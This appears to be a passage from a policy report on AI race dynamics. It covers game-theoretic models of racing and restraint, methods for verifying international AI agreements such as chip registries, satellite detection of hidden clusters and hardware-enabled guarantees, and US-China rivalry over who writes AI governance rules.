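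*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives an extreme version of this reasoning. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a number for the strength of the rivalry. Any country that pauses for safety while its rival continues becomes less secure by this measure, so every country invests too little in safety. The mathematics is sound, but the formula has no term for disaster. The paper justifies this omission on the grounds that domination by a rival is an immediate threat, while misaligned AI is a prospective one. A government that leaves disaster out of its security calculations will race, and the shared-interest argument is meant to persuade governments to include it.

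Fear of losing works differently from the wish to be ahead. Rendall and colleagues quoted a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat as worse than the risk of nuclear war. If losing in the original game is as bad as disaster, at −400, the switch stays at 10 per cent, because a state that is sure its rival will hold back has no defeat to fear. But with q at 12 per cent, a state must be about 96 per cent sure of its rival before it holds back, up from 75 per cent. A government that dreads defeat may therefore sincerely want an agreement and still demand very strong proof that its rival will comply.

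### What formal models of the race found

The formal study of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In their model, racing led competitors to skimp on safety to gain speed, and knowing too much about a rival's progress made this worse. But in the model, an AI disaster was no worse than losing the race, so fear of disaster could do little to restrain anyone.

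Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dropped that limit. In their model, two states choose once between pausing, which carries no risk, and racing, which brings a 15 per cent chance of disaster if the racer wins. They varied the gap between the two states' capabilities, the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. The most important variable was the harm from losing control, relative to the value of a safe victory.

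Their results fall into four "worlds". In Preemption, losing control would do little harm, and both states race. In Safe Harmony, it would do very great harm, and each state pauses whatever the other does. Trust lies between those two and is an assurance game. In Subversion, one state is well ahead and pauses, while the laggard races to overtake it.

The formulas in their appendix give the range of each world. When two states are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize and there is little uncertainty about the technology, both race if disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. They are in the Trust world between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, and each pauses regardless of the other only above that. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the lower limit of the Trust world falls to about 0.8. The worked game with q at 12 per cent falls in the Trust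 world. Its disaster is four times as bad as victory is good, and the model of Roussel and colleagues implies almost the same risks for evenly matched states: 15 per cent if both race and about 12 per cent if one does.

For a broad range of costs, two self-interested states could keep a moratorium if they trusted each other, but self-interest alone would not bring it about. This counters the claim that racing is always the better choice. However, the inputs are less certain than the formulas. The 15 per cent figure rests on surveys in which median estimates of the chance of human extinction were often around 5 per cent, while 38 to 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The paper cites open letters, opinion polls and the Bletchley summit as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control, but none of these shows that a government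 would pause. Aguirre, who campaigns against the race, co-wrote the paper.

An agreement must also survive the temptation to cheat after states have joined. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, studied this for a treaty that would rely on devices built into AI chips to show how their owners use them. They set the value of keeping the treaty at 1, and the value of either defeat or catastrophe at 0. A state keeps the treaty as long as

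U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Here U(W) is the value of winning, P(doom) is the chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to cheat wins. If victory is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the treaty holds unless the cheating state's chance of winning is above 74 per cent. If victory is worth 2, that limit drops to 56 per cent. Quick detection helps the treaty hold because it leaves the cheating state less time to build a lead.

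The condition also implies that even a state certain to win would not gain by cheating once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third when victory is worth 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print this limit as 1/U(W), which does not follow from their formula.) They acknowledge that it is unrealistic to treat defeat and catastrophe as equally bad, since states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Treating defeat as less bad could make cheating more tempting, because a state that cheated and lost the resulting race would lose less.

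### Stopping a race that has already begun

Tan (2025) reaches the most pessimistic result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan starts with a race already under way, in which each state expects its rival to deploy its system as soon as it can. If the rival's system escapes control, the state that waited is ruined too. A state therefore faces the risk of ruin whether it waits or deploys, so that risk cancels out of its decision and leaves only the prize to consider.

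In the worked game, this is the case where p equals q, so joining the race adds no danger. Against a rival that races, racing then beats holding back by 50(1 − p), whether the disaster is worth −400 or −4 million. With both risks at 15 per cent, the difference is 42.5. Tan used the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it, and found that the region widens as the disaster gets worse. Tan also predicted that smaller disasters would not deter anyone, because the winner would still get the prize. If so, incidents like the Hugging Face attack may frighten governments but not slow them down.

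But Tan's argument assumes that nothing will stop the rival from racing. With both risks at 15 per cent, racing against a restrained rival has a payoff of only 25, half the payoff from joint restraint, so two states that could stop at the same moment would not want to start again. The danger also doesn't fully cancel out if a second racer adds to it, either because both then hurry more or because there are two systems that might escape.

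Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, had found that restraint could be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeded the advantage of moving first. Tan attributed the difference between the two results to timing, since the RAND model deals with states that have not yet begun to race. Together, the results suggest that fear of disaster can keep states from starting a race, but that they also need an agreement to end one.

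Real races last for years, and each side can watch the other and react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled such a race between two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable pattern. If it is high, perpetual racing is no longer stable, and the firms can settle into "pacing", which means advancing no faster than safety research allows. At intermediate risk, either pattern can be stable.

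One example shows how little may separate the two patterns. Both firms would be better off pacing, but the leader faces a rival that will race whatever happens. Slowing down for a while would bring the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit. Racing at once would bring 0.3448, about 1.5 per cent more, so the leader races and gives up a period of safety.

How quickly rivals can react also affects whether rivalry makes restraint harder or easier. In the worked game, caring about relative gains made restraint harder, because a state that broke away won before its rival could respond. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the opposite result when firms see each other's moves at once and the risk above the safety level is constant. In that case, the more each firm's progress hurts the other, the easier pacing is to sustain. A firm that speeds up gains no lead, because its rival follows immediately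 and their advances largely cancel out. When firms can hide their progress, the temptation to speed up returns, since a cheat can build a lasting lead before anyone notices. This is a practical problem because companies keep their strongest models in-house for long periods.

Fudenberg and Koh thought that their results might also apply to the United States and China. The firms in their model care only about lost profits, and the researchers noted that pacing would be easier for firms that also counted the harm to society. A government has more to lose than profits, which is a reason to expect states to be more cautious than the firms in the model.

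### Where the models are weakest

Most of these models have only two players, and all treat each player as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues pointed out that an American president also plays a domestic game, with an election every four years, and may win it with policies that harm the country in the long run. Companies complicate matters further. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a study of role-playing games about AI development, describes races between companies, between companies with state backing and directly between states. Companies were especially likely to race one another when governments gave them broad autonomy and ignored the risks. A race between companies may be less hopeless than one between states because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues observed, companies must obey national laws, whereas states are notorious for breaking treaties.

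There may also be more than two racers. Roussel and colleagues expected extra players to make a moratorium harder to sustain, based on *Racing to the Precipice*, which allowed for any number of teams. Rendall and colleagues cited a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few such programmes could afford to build a frontier model, and Roussel and colleagues justified modelling only two players by citing the enormous concentration of computing power and talent. But every additional developer matters, because the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one would go ahead with it.

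Another weakness is that the worked game assumes the players know the odds. Raising the risk from 5 to 12 per cent reverses its conclusion, and no survey or laboratory test can distinguish those risks for a technology that doesn't exist yet. A state may also doubt that joint restraint is as safe as the models assume. In the simulation games, players usually still had to roll dice to determine the outcome, even when everyone had kept an agreement to slow down. If joint restraint left a 3 per cent chance of disaster, its value in the worked game would fall from 50 to 36.5. A state could then get more by racing alone with q at 12 per cent, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. A global body therefore has a better chance of keeping its members if it makes AI safer as well as slowing its development.

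The players also share the same beliefs, but real governments may not. Suppose one government thinks q is 12 per cent and the other thinks it is 5 per cent. The more worried government would hold back if its rival did, but the rival will race whatever happens. If the worried government knows this, its best choice is to race too, since racing gives it −17.5 and holding back gives it −48. Persuading one rival that AI is dangerous may therefore achieve nothing until somebody persuades the other.

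Mistaken beliefs about the rival can have the same effect. In an assurance game, a false belief that the other side is racing is enough to make both sides race. Rendall and colleagues doubted that China was racing to superintelligence, but warned that it might feel compelled to start if belief in a race spread.

#### A state that is clearly ahead

The models differ most about a state with a clear lead. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the leader is easier to persuade to pause than the laggard. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, and the other conditions are as before, it pauses once disaster is about as bad as victory is good, even if its rival races. The laggard joins the pause only once disaster is about 3.7 times as bad as victory is good.

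Aarne and Petrie came closer to the opposite view. They thought a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still sign a treaty under plausible assumptions. But with the values from their main example, racing would be worth 1.08 to that leader and the treaty only 1, so the leader would refuse to sign unless it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 per cent or the laggard offered concessions.

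The results differ because restraint affects the lead differently in each case. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that pauses together with its rival keeps its 90 per cent chance of winning, so it loses almost nothing by pausing. Aarne and Petrie assumed a roughly equal treaty, under which the leader gives up its advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader has to let its rival catch up before the two can pace together, and it refuses to do so if safety research is too far behind. A leading power is therefore likely to accept rules that preserve its lead and resist rules that erase it, while the laggard prefers the opposite.

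Some advocates of racing hope to use a lead to make AI safe. In an influential 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to build up a "healthy lead" and use part of it for this purpose. Rendall and colleagues objected that he seemed to assume that China would not attack before it lost the race, and that Washington would want to use its lead this way. They saw little sign that the Trump administration cared whether superintelligence would be aligned. If the models that predict reluctance among leading states are right, the leader would also need others' consent less as its lead grew, and so would have less reason to negotiate the safety rules that the lead was supposed to make possible.

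### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared this problem to the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. A state that doesn't know whether it will win an AI race has reason to want rules that limit the race and protect the loser. As it becomes more confident of winning, it may want fewer rules, or rules that mainly keep others out.

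In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued for making a deal early. They said a state should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling all of them. The expected share is the same, but superintelligence could create so much wealth that the first fifth would meet almost every need a country has, and the rest would add much less. Before the race to superintelligence is decided, the United States and China could each gain by promising to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. Afterwards, the winner would no longer have this reason to share.

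The worked game leaves this out because it sets the value of joint restraint at 50, the same as an even chance of 100. If a guaranteed half were worth 70 to each state, restraint would become stable at a q of 6 per cent instead of 10. Even governments that don't think AI especially dangerous might then prefer a deal.

A promise to share the prize can also work while states are racing, because it makes losing less frightening, which is why Tan proposed it. Suppose whoever wins safely must give the loser part of the prize of 100. With q at 12 per cent, a transfer of 35 is enough to make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma with q at 5 per cent, 27 is enough. If joining the race adds no danger, as in Tan's case, only an even split removes a state's incentive to race when its rival is racing.

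The argument is weaker for a government that cares mostly about being ahead. If a state values only its lead over its rival, an equal share is worth nothing to it, and an even chance of victory or defeat is also worth nothing on average. Such a state has no reason to prefer the certain deal to the gamble.

Timing is also a problem, because a deal is easiest while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence, but governments will take it seriously only once they believe superintelligence is near. The evidence that convinces them may also show who is ahead. If a warning came from one country's laboratories, for instance, governments would learn both that the danger is real and that this country is probably leading.

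The hardest problem is making the promise believable, because if superintelligence is as powerful as advocates suppose, nobody could force the winner to keep its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse accepted that this would be very challenging and suggested that AI might help. Until it can, the laggard would do well to insist on receiving something during the race, such as access to advanced models or a share of the income from them, while it can still retaliate if the leader stops sharing.

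## Checking that others keep the agreement

In the assurance game described earlier, a state should hold back only if it is about 75 per cent sure that its rival will too. A government can accept every premise of the shared-interest argument and still be less sure than that, because companies train AI models in closed buildings and can keep the results secret for months. It therefore needs some way to check, but inspectors who look closely enough at a data centre to catch cheating may also learn things its owner has good reason to hide.

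### Why inspections are hard to accept

States spent about 2.2 per cent of the world's output on their armed forces in 2016, although agreed limits could have left them all better off. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that such agreements are rare because inspections thorough enough to expose cheating often leave the inspected state insecure. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons, for example, may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman thought the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, was incomplete because a state can prove that it is keeping an agreement by allowing inspections.

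In their model, one state may arm secretly while the other watches. An agreement without inspectors is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, where λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, G is what success is worth to the cheat compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. On the left, S is the value that the agreement saves and a cheat would lose, and τ is the chance that the other side's spies notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The discount factor δ, slightly below 1, makes future payoffs count for a little less.

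Suppose S is 100, G is 500, k is 5 and λ is 10 per cent, and ignore δ. The temptation is then 45, so cheating must be discovered at least 45 per cent of the time. Successful arming always becomes known in this model, which provides 10 of those percentage points, and the spies must notice about 39 per cent of the other attempts. If they would notice only 20 per cent, the agreement needs inspectors. But if what the inspectors learn would help one side win a war, the other side won't let them in. AI may be a harder case than the weapons in the model, because a state that secretly built a much more capable system could continue to hide it.

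Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which spies could count. All these cases involved weapons that people had to go and look at. With AI, software could in principle do some of the checking and report only whether the owner had kept the rules. This would ease the trade-off between checking compliance and exposing secrets, though how much depends on what the inspector needs to know.

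### What an inspector would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides compliance checking into four parts for AI work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. Inspectors must confirm that declared models came from the training their owners described, that these models have the properties the rules require, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. Doing only three of these well is little help, because a cheat will exploit the weakest check.

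#### Where the chips are

New chips are fairly easy to follow because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits. A registry could record each chip from the factory to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expected such tracking to work today, since in the worst case governments could halt production at the few factories involved.

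Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's AI chips, had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, that were diverted to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Tracing individual shipments evidently catches only a small part of the traffic.

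A remote check could also confirm where registered chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one in which a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Nobody yet uses this check to enforce export controls, but existing technology would allow it, and the paper rates the method as not invasive.

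A rival with a complete register would know the location and size of every data centre, which would help its military planners choose targets. But satellite images already show the largest sites, so a state gives up less by accepting this check than by accepting the others.

#### What the chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model or run an old one for its users. Epoch AI acknowledged in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a data centre from outside may not show who uses it or how much. Meters inside the building help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software that analyses power use, network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but that nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work.

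A stronger check is to record the traffic between chips, pick a random sample of the declared work and run it again. If the results don't match, the owner has described the work falsely. But rerunning the work requires the code, the data and the model's weights, which developers guard more closely than anything else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes installing narrow-purpose verification devices in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have verified. Ideally, these would prove compliance without exposing either side's most important secrets. The Initiative conceded that a scheme good enough for road traffic figures might be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. Model weights are at least a very large file, which is slow to smuggle out through a narrow connection, but a clever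 training method may fit on a page.

Inspection visits also create a risk of spying. Shah and Feldman (2026), writing in Lawfare about American and Chinese companies that rent space in the same buildings, pointed out that a spy with physical access can plant a listening device or alter the hardware without complex hacking. An inspector could do the same during a visit.

#### How capable the model is

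The Call for Control would have states meet when AI crosses capability thresholds, so somebody must test the models to measure their capability. That includes models that a company uses internally and keeps secret. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered these harder to monitor than models deployed to the public. A rival would learn from the test results who is ahead and perhaps what a model can do in a cyberattack, and the inspectors' copy of the model might leak.

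Chatham House, a London think tank, judged that China cannot accept rules that would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. That rules out the most direct check for now, but perhaps not a test that runs on sealed equipment and reports only a pass or a fail. Baker and colleagues warned that proof of a pass doesn't show that the test measures the danger.

#### Military uses

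Governments want to limit the military uses of a technology without losing its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe studied this dilemma across many technologies in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). It is acute for AI because the same chips, and often the same models, serve both uses. Baker and colleagues noted that small models may be enough for many narrow military jobs. Limits on large-scale training would not catch these models.

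A state could ask to exempt its military data centres from inspection, but a state that wanted to cheat would then do the forbidden training there. Scher and Thiergart recommended keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors could visit the data centres without seeing the installations. That helps with new buildings, but some work must stay on a base. For that work, an agreement might cap the number of chips allowed inside and have inspectors count them at the gate. The inspectors would learn how much computing power the armed forces had, but not what they used it for.

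### How large a hidden cluster would matter

If a state declares most of its chips and hides the rest, the number it must hide to break the agreement depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposals that cap the number of operations used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the lowest cap, at 10²⁴ operations. Two others set caps a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷.

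One H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a hidden cluster achieved 40 per cent of that speed, it would break the two limits after roughly these times:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years |
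| 100,000 | 100 to 150 MW | 7 hours | 10 months |

Under the looser limit, only a cluster of around 100,000 chips is an urgent worry, but under the stricter one, a cluster that fits in a shipping container is enough. Scher and colleagues would therefore also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. However, a state that already had a dangerous model could cheat by modifying or running it, which takes far fewer chips than training one from scratch.

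Satellites are the best way to find a large cluster, and they can be used without the permission of the country being observed. In practice, they can detect data centres down to about 10 MW. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten reported, software found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site is recognisable by its cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 chips fits on 2,000 square metres but needs the kind of cooling towers that only 3 per cent of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have. The equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's or a hospital's, and the equipment for 100 looks like ordinary air conditioning.

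Other methods also weaken as the cluster shrinks. A constant 10 MW load stands out in electricity records, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and the records belong to utilities in the country under suspicion. Drones take sharper pictures than satellites but need access to the airspace. The chance of a whistleblower depends on how many people know about the site. If 400 people know and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody will is 87 per cent. With 40 people, it is 18 per cent.

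All this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they thought clusters at the upper end would be difficult to hide. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) concluded that a rich state could train a frontier model on the seabed at great cost, but that satellites and ship tracking would have a good chance of detecting the construction.

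It is hard to estimate from public information how reliably intelligence agencies would find a hidden cluster, but the success rate they would need can be calculated. Suppose a government starts out 60 per cent sure that its rival has no secret cluster. If it searches in a way that would find such a cluster half the time, and finds nothing, its confidence rises to 75 per cent, about the level required in the assurance game. A government that dreads defeat as much as disaster needed about 96 per cent. To reach that from 60 per cent, its search would have to be able to find a secret cluster 94 per cent of the time.

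If three independent methods each had a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster, together they would find 78 per cent of such clusters. Real methods are less independent, because a cluster in a mountain tunnel with its own power station would escape both the satellites and the electricity records. With today's methods, a moderately suspicious government could probably get the assurance it needs about clusters of 100,000 chips, but it could not get it about clusters of 1,000.

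### Which methods are ready

The methods that work today mostly rely on people and pictures. Those that would protect secrets best still need years of engineering.

| Method | Main question it answers | What a rival may learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other national intelligence | Where large data centres are | What it can find without consent | In use |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Whether anyone is cheating | Anything the staff know | Little preparation needed |
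| Chip registry and supply-chain tracking | Where new chips go | Size and location of data centres | Feasible now, weak for chips already sold |
| Permanent on-site inspectors | What the chips are doing | Layout, hardware and possibly code | Feasible now if states admit them |
| Network taps and power sensors | What the chips are doing | Little, if the analysis is secure | A few years with serious effort |
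| Hardware-enabled guarantees | What the chips are doing, with the option of blocking it | Little, if nobody can tamper with them | About 5½ to 8 years |

Experts disagree about how much of this is needed before states can sign an agreement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concluded that existing hardware would be enough to verify some agreements, and that verifying rules for data centres could be possible within a few years. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those most needed for a treaty were the least mature. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because devices that inspectors add to existing data centres can be ready sooner than new chips. Baker and colleagues also favoured adding such devices, but expected determined cheats to get round them until researchers had solved a long list of problems.

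Koopmanschap and Barten thought permanent inspectors would be enough even without new technology, because the inspectors could switch off any chips whose work they could not verify. But Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only whether this was technically feasible. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state will refuse inspectors, no matter how effective, if what they learn would threaten its security.

#### Hardware-enabled guarantees

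Hardware-enabled guarantees would build part of the inspection into the chip's casing. In the design Aarne and Petrie studied, a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitors the instructions and data passing in and out. It can report how much computation the chip has done, or block work that breaks a rule, without revealing the data. Ansari estimated that the new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough data centres. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that could do a cruder version of the job, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and Ansari rated them the weakest option against a determined cheat.

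Each side would have to believe that the other had not built in a secret way to bypass the device. People have speculated, for example, that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggested that rivals could design the device together from scratch, or that each chip could carry two guard processors, one from each bloc, and lock down if their outputs differed. Inspectors would also test a random sample from the factory. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of sampling at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. This would help protect against a secret training run, which needs thousands of chips. It would do much less to prevent theft, because one compromised device may be enough to extract a model.

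A device that can block forbidden work might also let a foreign power shut down a country's data centres. Baker and colleagues therefore urged caution about combining verification with enforcement, and suggested requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Some governments may prefer devices that can report forbidden work but not block it.

#### Spies instead of inspectors

States can avoid much of the trade-off by relying on their own intelligence agencies. Coe and Vaynman found that most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on something visible from outside, such as the number or size of very large data centres. That limit would also affect ordinary customers, whom most of those centres serve, and it would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model in a permitted centre.

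Spying also works better for some members than for others. The United States and China could watch each other, but a country with few satellites would have to trust what they told it. Third parties would also find it hard to check an accusation based on secret sources, which the accuser may not want to reveal. A global body could help by collecting evidence from several governments and sending its own inspectors, if members had agreed in advance to let them in.

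### If better algorithms need fewer chips

All these methods depend on dangerous AI needing a lot of computing power. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less, and methods that spread training across distant sites reduce the need for one big building. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a job that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in a little over three years, which is about the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find. By the time hardware-enabled guarantees were widespread, on Ansari's estimates, the same job would take about 400 to 2,200 chips.

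One reply is that large clusters still matter at the frontier. Baker and colleagues made this point after the Chinese company DeepSeek produced its R1 model, which many people took as proof that training had become cheap. Better algorithms also make a big cluster more productive, so whoever has the most chips tends to stay ahead. But an agreement meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger has to stop anyone from reaching that level, and a small cluster will eventually be enough to reach it.

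Koopmanschap and Barten offered a better answer, which is to track each chip individually. This works about as well for a hundred chips as for a hundred thousand. If a registry covered all new chips from the day an agreement began, inspectors would only have to find the old ones. This is a strong argument for starting the registry before states agree on any limits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that export controls offer a chance to test the tools.

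Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict research that improves algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions but does not specify which research they should cover. These checks involve questioning scientists about their ideas, which reveals more to a rival than counting chips does. A small team with a good idea is also easier to hide than a data centre.

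Ansari warned that chip-making may not stay concentrated in a few companies for much longer than it would take to develop the most important devices. If governments wait for conclusive proof of the danger before funding this work, the devices may be ready only after chip-making has spread too widely for anyone to insist on them.

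## The United States and China compete over who sets the rules

Inspectors can check whether states follow the rules, but the United States and China each want to write them. They are competing for agenda control, the power to decide which questions a body takes up, in which forum, and whose draft negotiators start from. A government that believes AI is dangerous and that the world needs common rules can still prefer having no body to having one that its rival steers.

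In 1978, the political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal used a model of votes on public budgets to show why it matters who drafts a proposal. To apply their reasoning to AI, suppose two states are negotiating how much developers must disclose, on a scale from 0 to 10. No rule exists yet, so the current level is 0. One state wants a light rule, at 3, and the other a strict one, at 8. Each prefers whatever is closer to its favourite, so the state that wants 3 will accept anything below 6 rather than have no rule. If the other state writes the draft and allows no amendments, it will propose just under 6. If the state that wants 3 writes the draft, it can propose exactly 3, and the other will sign because 3 is closer to 8 than 0 is.

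Both states want a rule here, and both would sign either draft. But while the state that wants a strict rule gains from either one, the state that wants a light rule gains almost nothing from its rival's draft, so even a small drawback to membership would make it refuse. A government that is fairly content with the status quo therefore has the most reason to insist on writing the draft. Real negotiations allow amendments, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

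American and Chinese influence also depends on the forum. Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, where only Paraguay joined the United States in opposing the appointment of the UN panel's AI experts. The United States can choose the members of a coalition it founds. China has many friends among the developing countries that make up most of the UN, but it doesn't belong to the G7.

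### What Washington rejects

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He argued that AI could not lead to a better future if it was subject to bureaucracies and centralised control. On 22 September, the day after the launch of the Call for Control, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Kovac reported in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026).

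One reason Trump gave was that the people who warn that AI will kill everyone are the same people who said global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. He also said that whoever masters AI first will win, and that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution.

The comparison with climate change is a poor argument. The 12-year figure comes from a 2018 IPCC report on how fast emissions would have to fall to limit warming to 1.5 degrees, and the report did not predict that everyone would be dead by 2030. The people warning about AI are also different, and include Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run two of the American companies whose growth Trump wants to protect.

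His other two reasons are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on AI being safe. Someone can believe that AI might escape control and still think coming second would be worse.

That makes it hard to say which premise of the shared-interest argument the administration denies. Trump denied premise 1, that uncontrolled AI would harm every country, when he mocked the warnings. But in the same speech he accepted that the technology "brings challenges", according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. At the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November, he called it "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people had to watch, VOA reported. So he seems to accept that AI poses some danger, but one far less severe than extinction.

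The administration denies premises 3 and 4 more firmly. Kratsios expects central control to do harm, so he doesn't believe that a common body would lower the danger. Trump thinks the United States would lose too much by joining, whether in growth or in its lead over China. He told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", in a speech that also asked people to be careful with the technology. A frightening incident might therefore change his mind about the danger without weakening his opposition to a global body, and he could respond with American rules instead.

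The administration has been more willing to support international action when it could set the terms. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House told officials to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies and to use America's position in them to promote the American approach. Two months later, Trump proposed to the General Assembly an AI system for verifying that countries were complying with the Biological Weapons Convention, and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. He was willing to propose weapons treaty verification, one of the most intrusive forms of international governance, when the design would be American.

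### Chip controls and Pax Silica

The United States can also make rules for other countries without an international organisation. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It has allowed some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200 processors. In effect, each licence is a rule about how much computing power Chinese developers may have. American officials write these rules without a vote from China and can change them during a trade negotiation.

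China objects that the controls hold back its companies, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) noted. In July, Xi Jinping warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* took this as a clear rebuke of American policy.

This dispute weakens the shared-interest argument with both governments. Chinese officials have reason to suspect that American warnings about dangerous AI are another excuse for withholding chips, and American officials that Chinese calls for fair and open cooperation are an attempt to get them. Each side may be partly right, and officials can hold these suspicions while still believing that AI could escape control.

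The controls may also make a future agreement harder to verify, because they give China a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and a chip registry works best while only a few factories can make advanced chips. But while the controls work, they reduce the computing power available to America's main competitor, which some officials in Washington would call a safety measure in itself.

Pax Silica is an American coalition built on the same idea. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its members want to rely less on suppliers that might cut them off, chiefly China, which refines most of the world's rare earths and tightened its export rules for them in 2025. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first to join. India joined at the New Delhi summit, where Kratsios rejected global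 governance.

The United States is evidently willing to organise other countries around AI. But Pax Silica deals with supply chains, and joining it doesn't commit a country to test a model or report a model's escape, so a member could meet all its commitments without helping to control AI.

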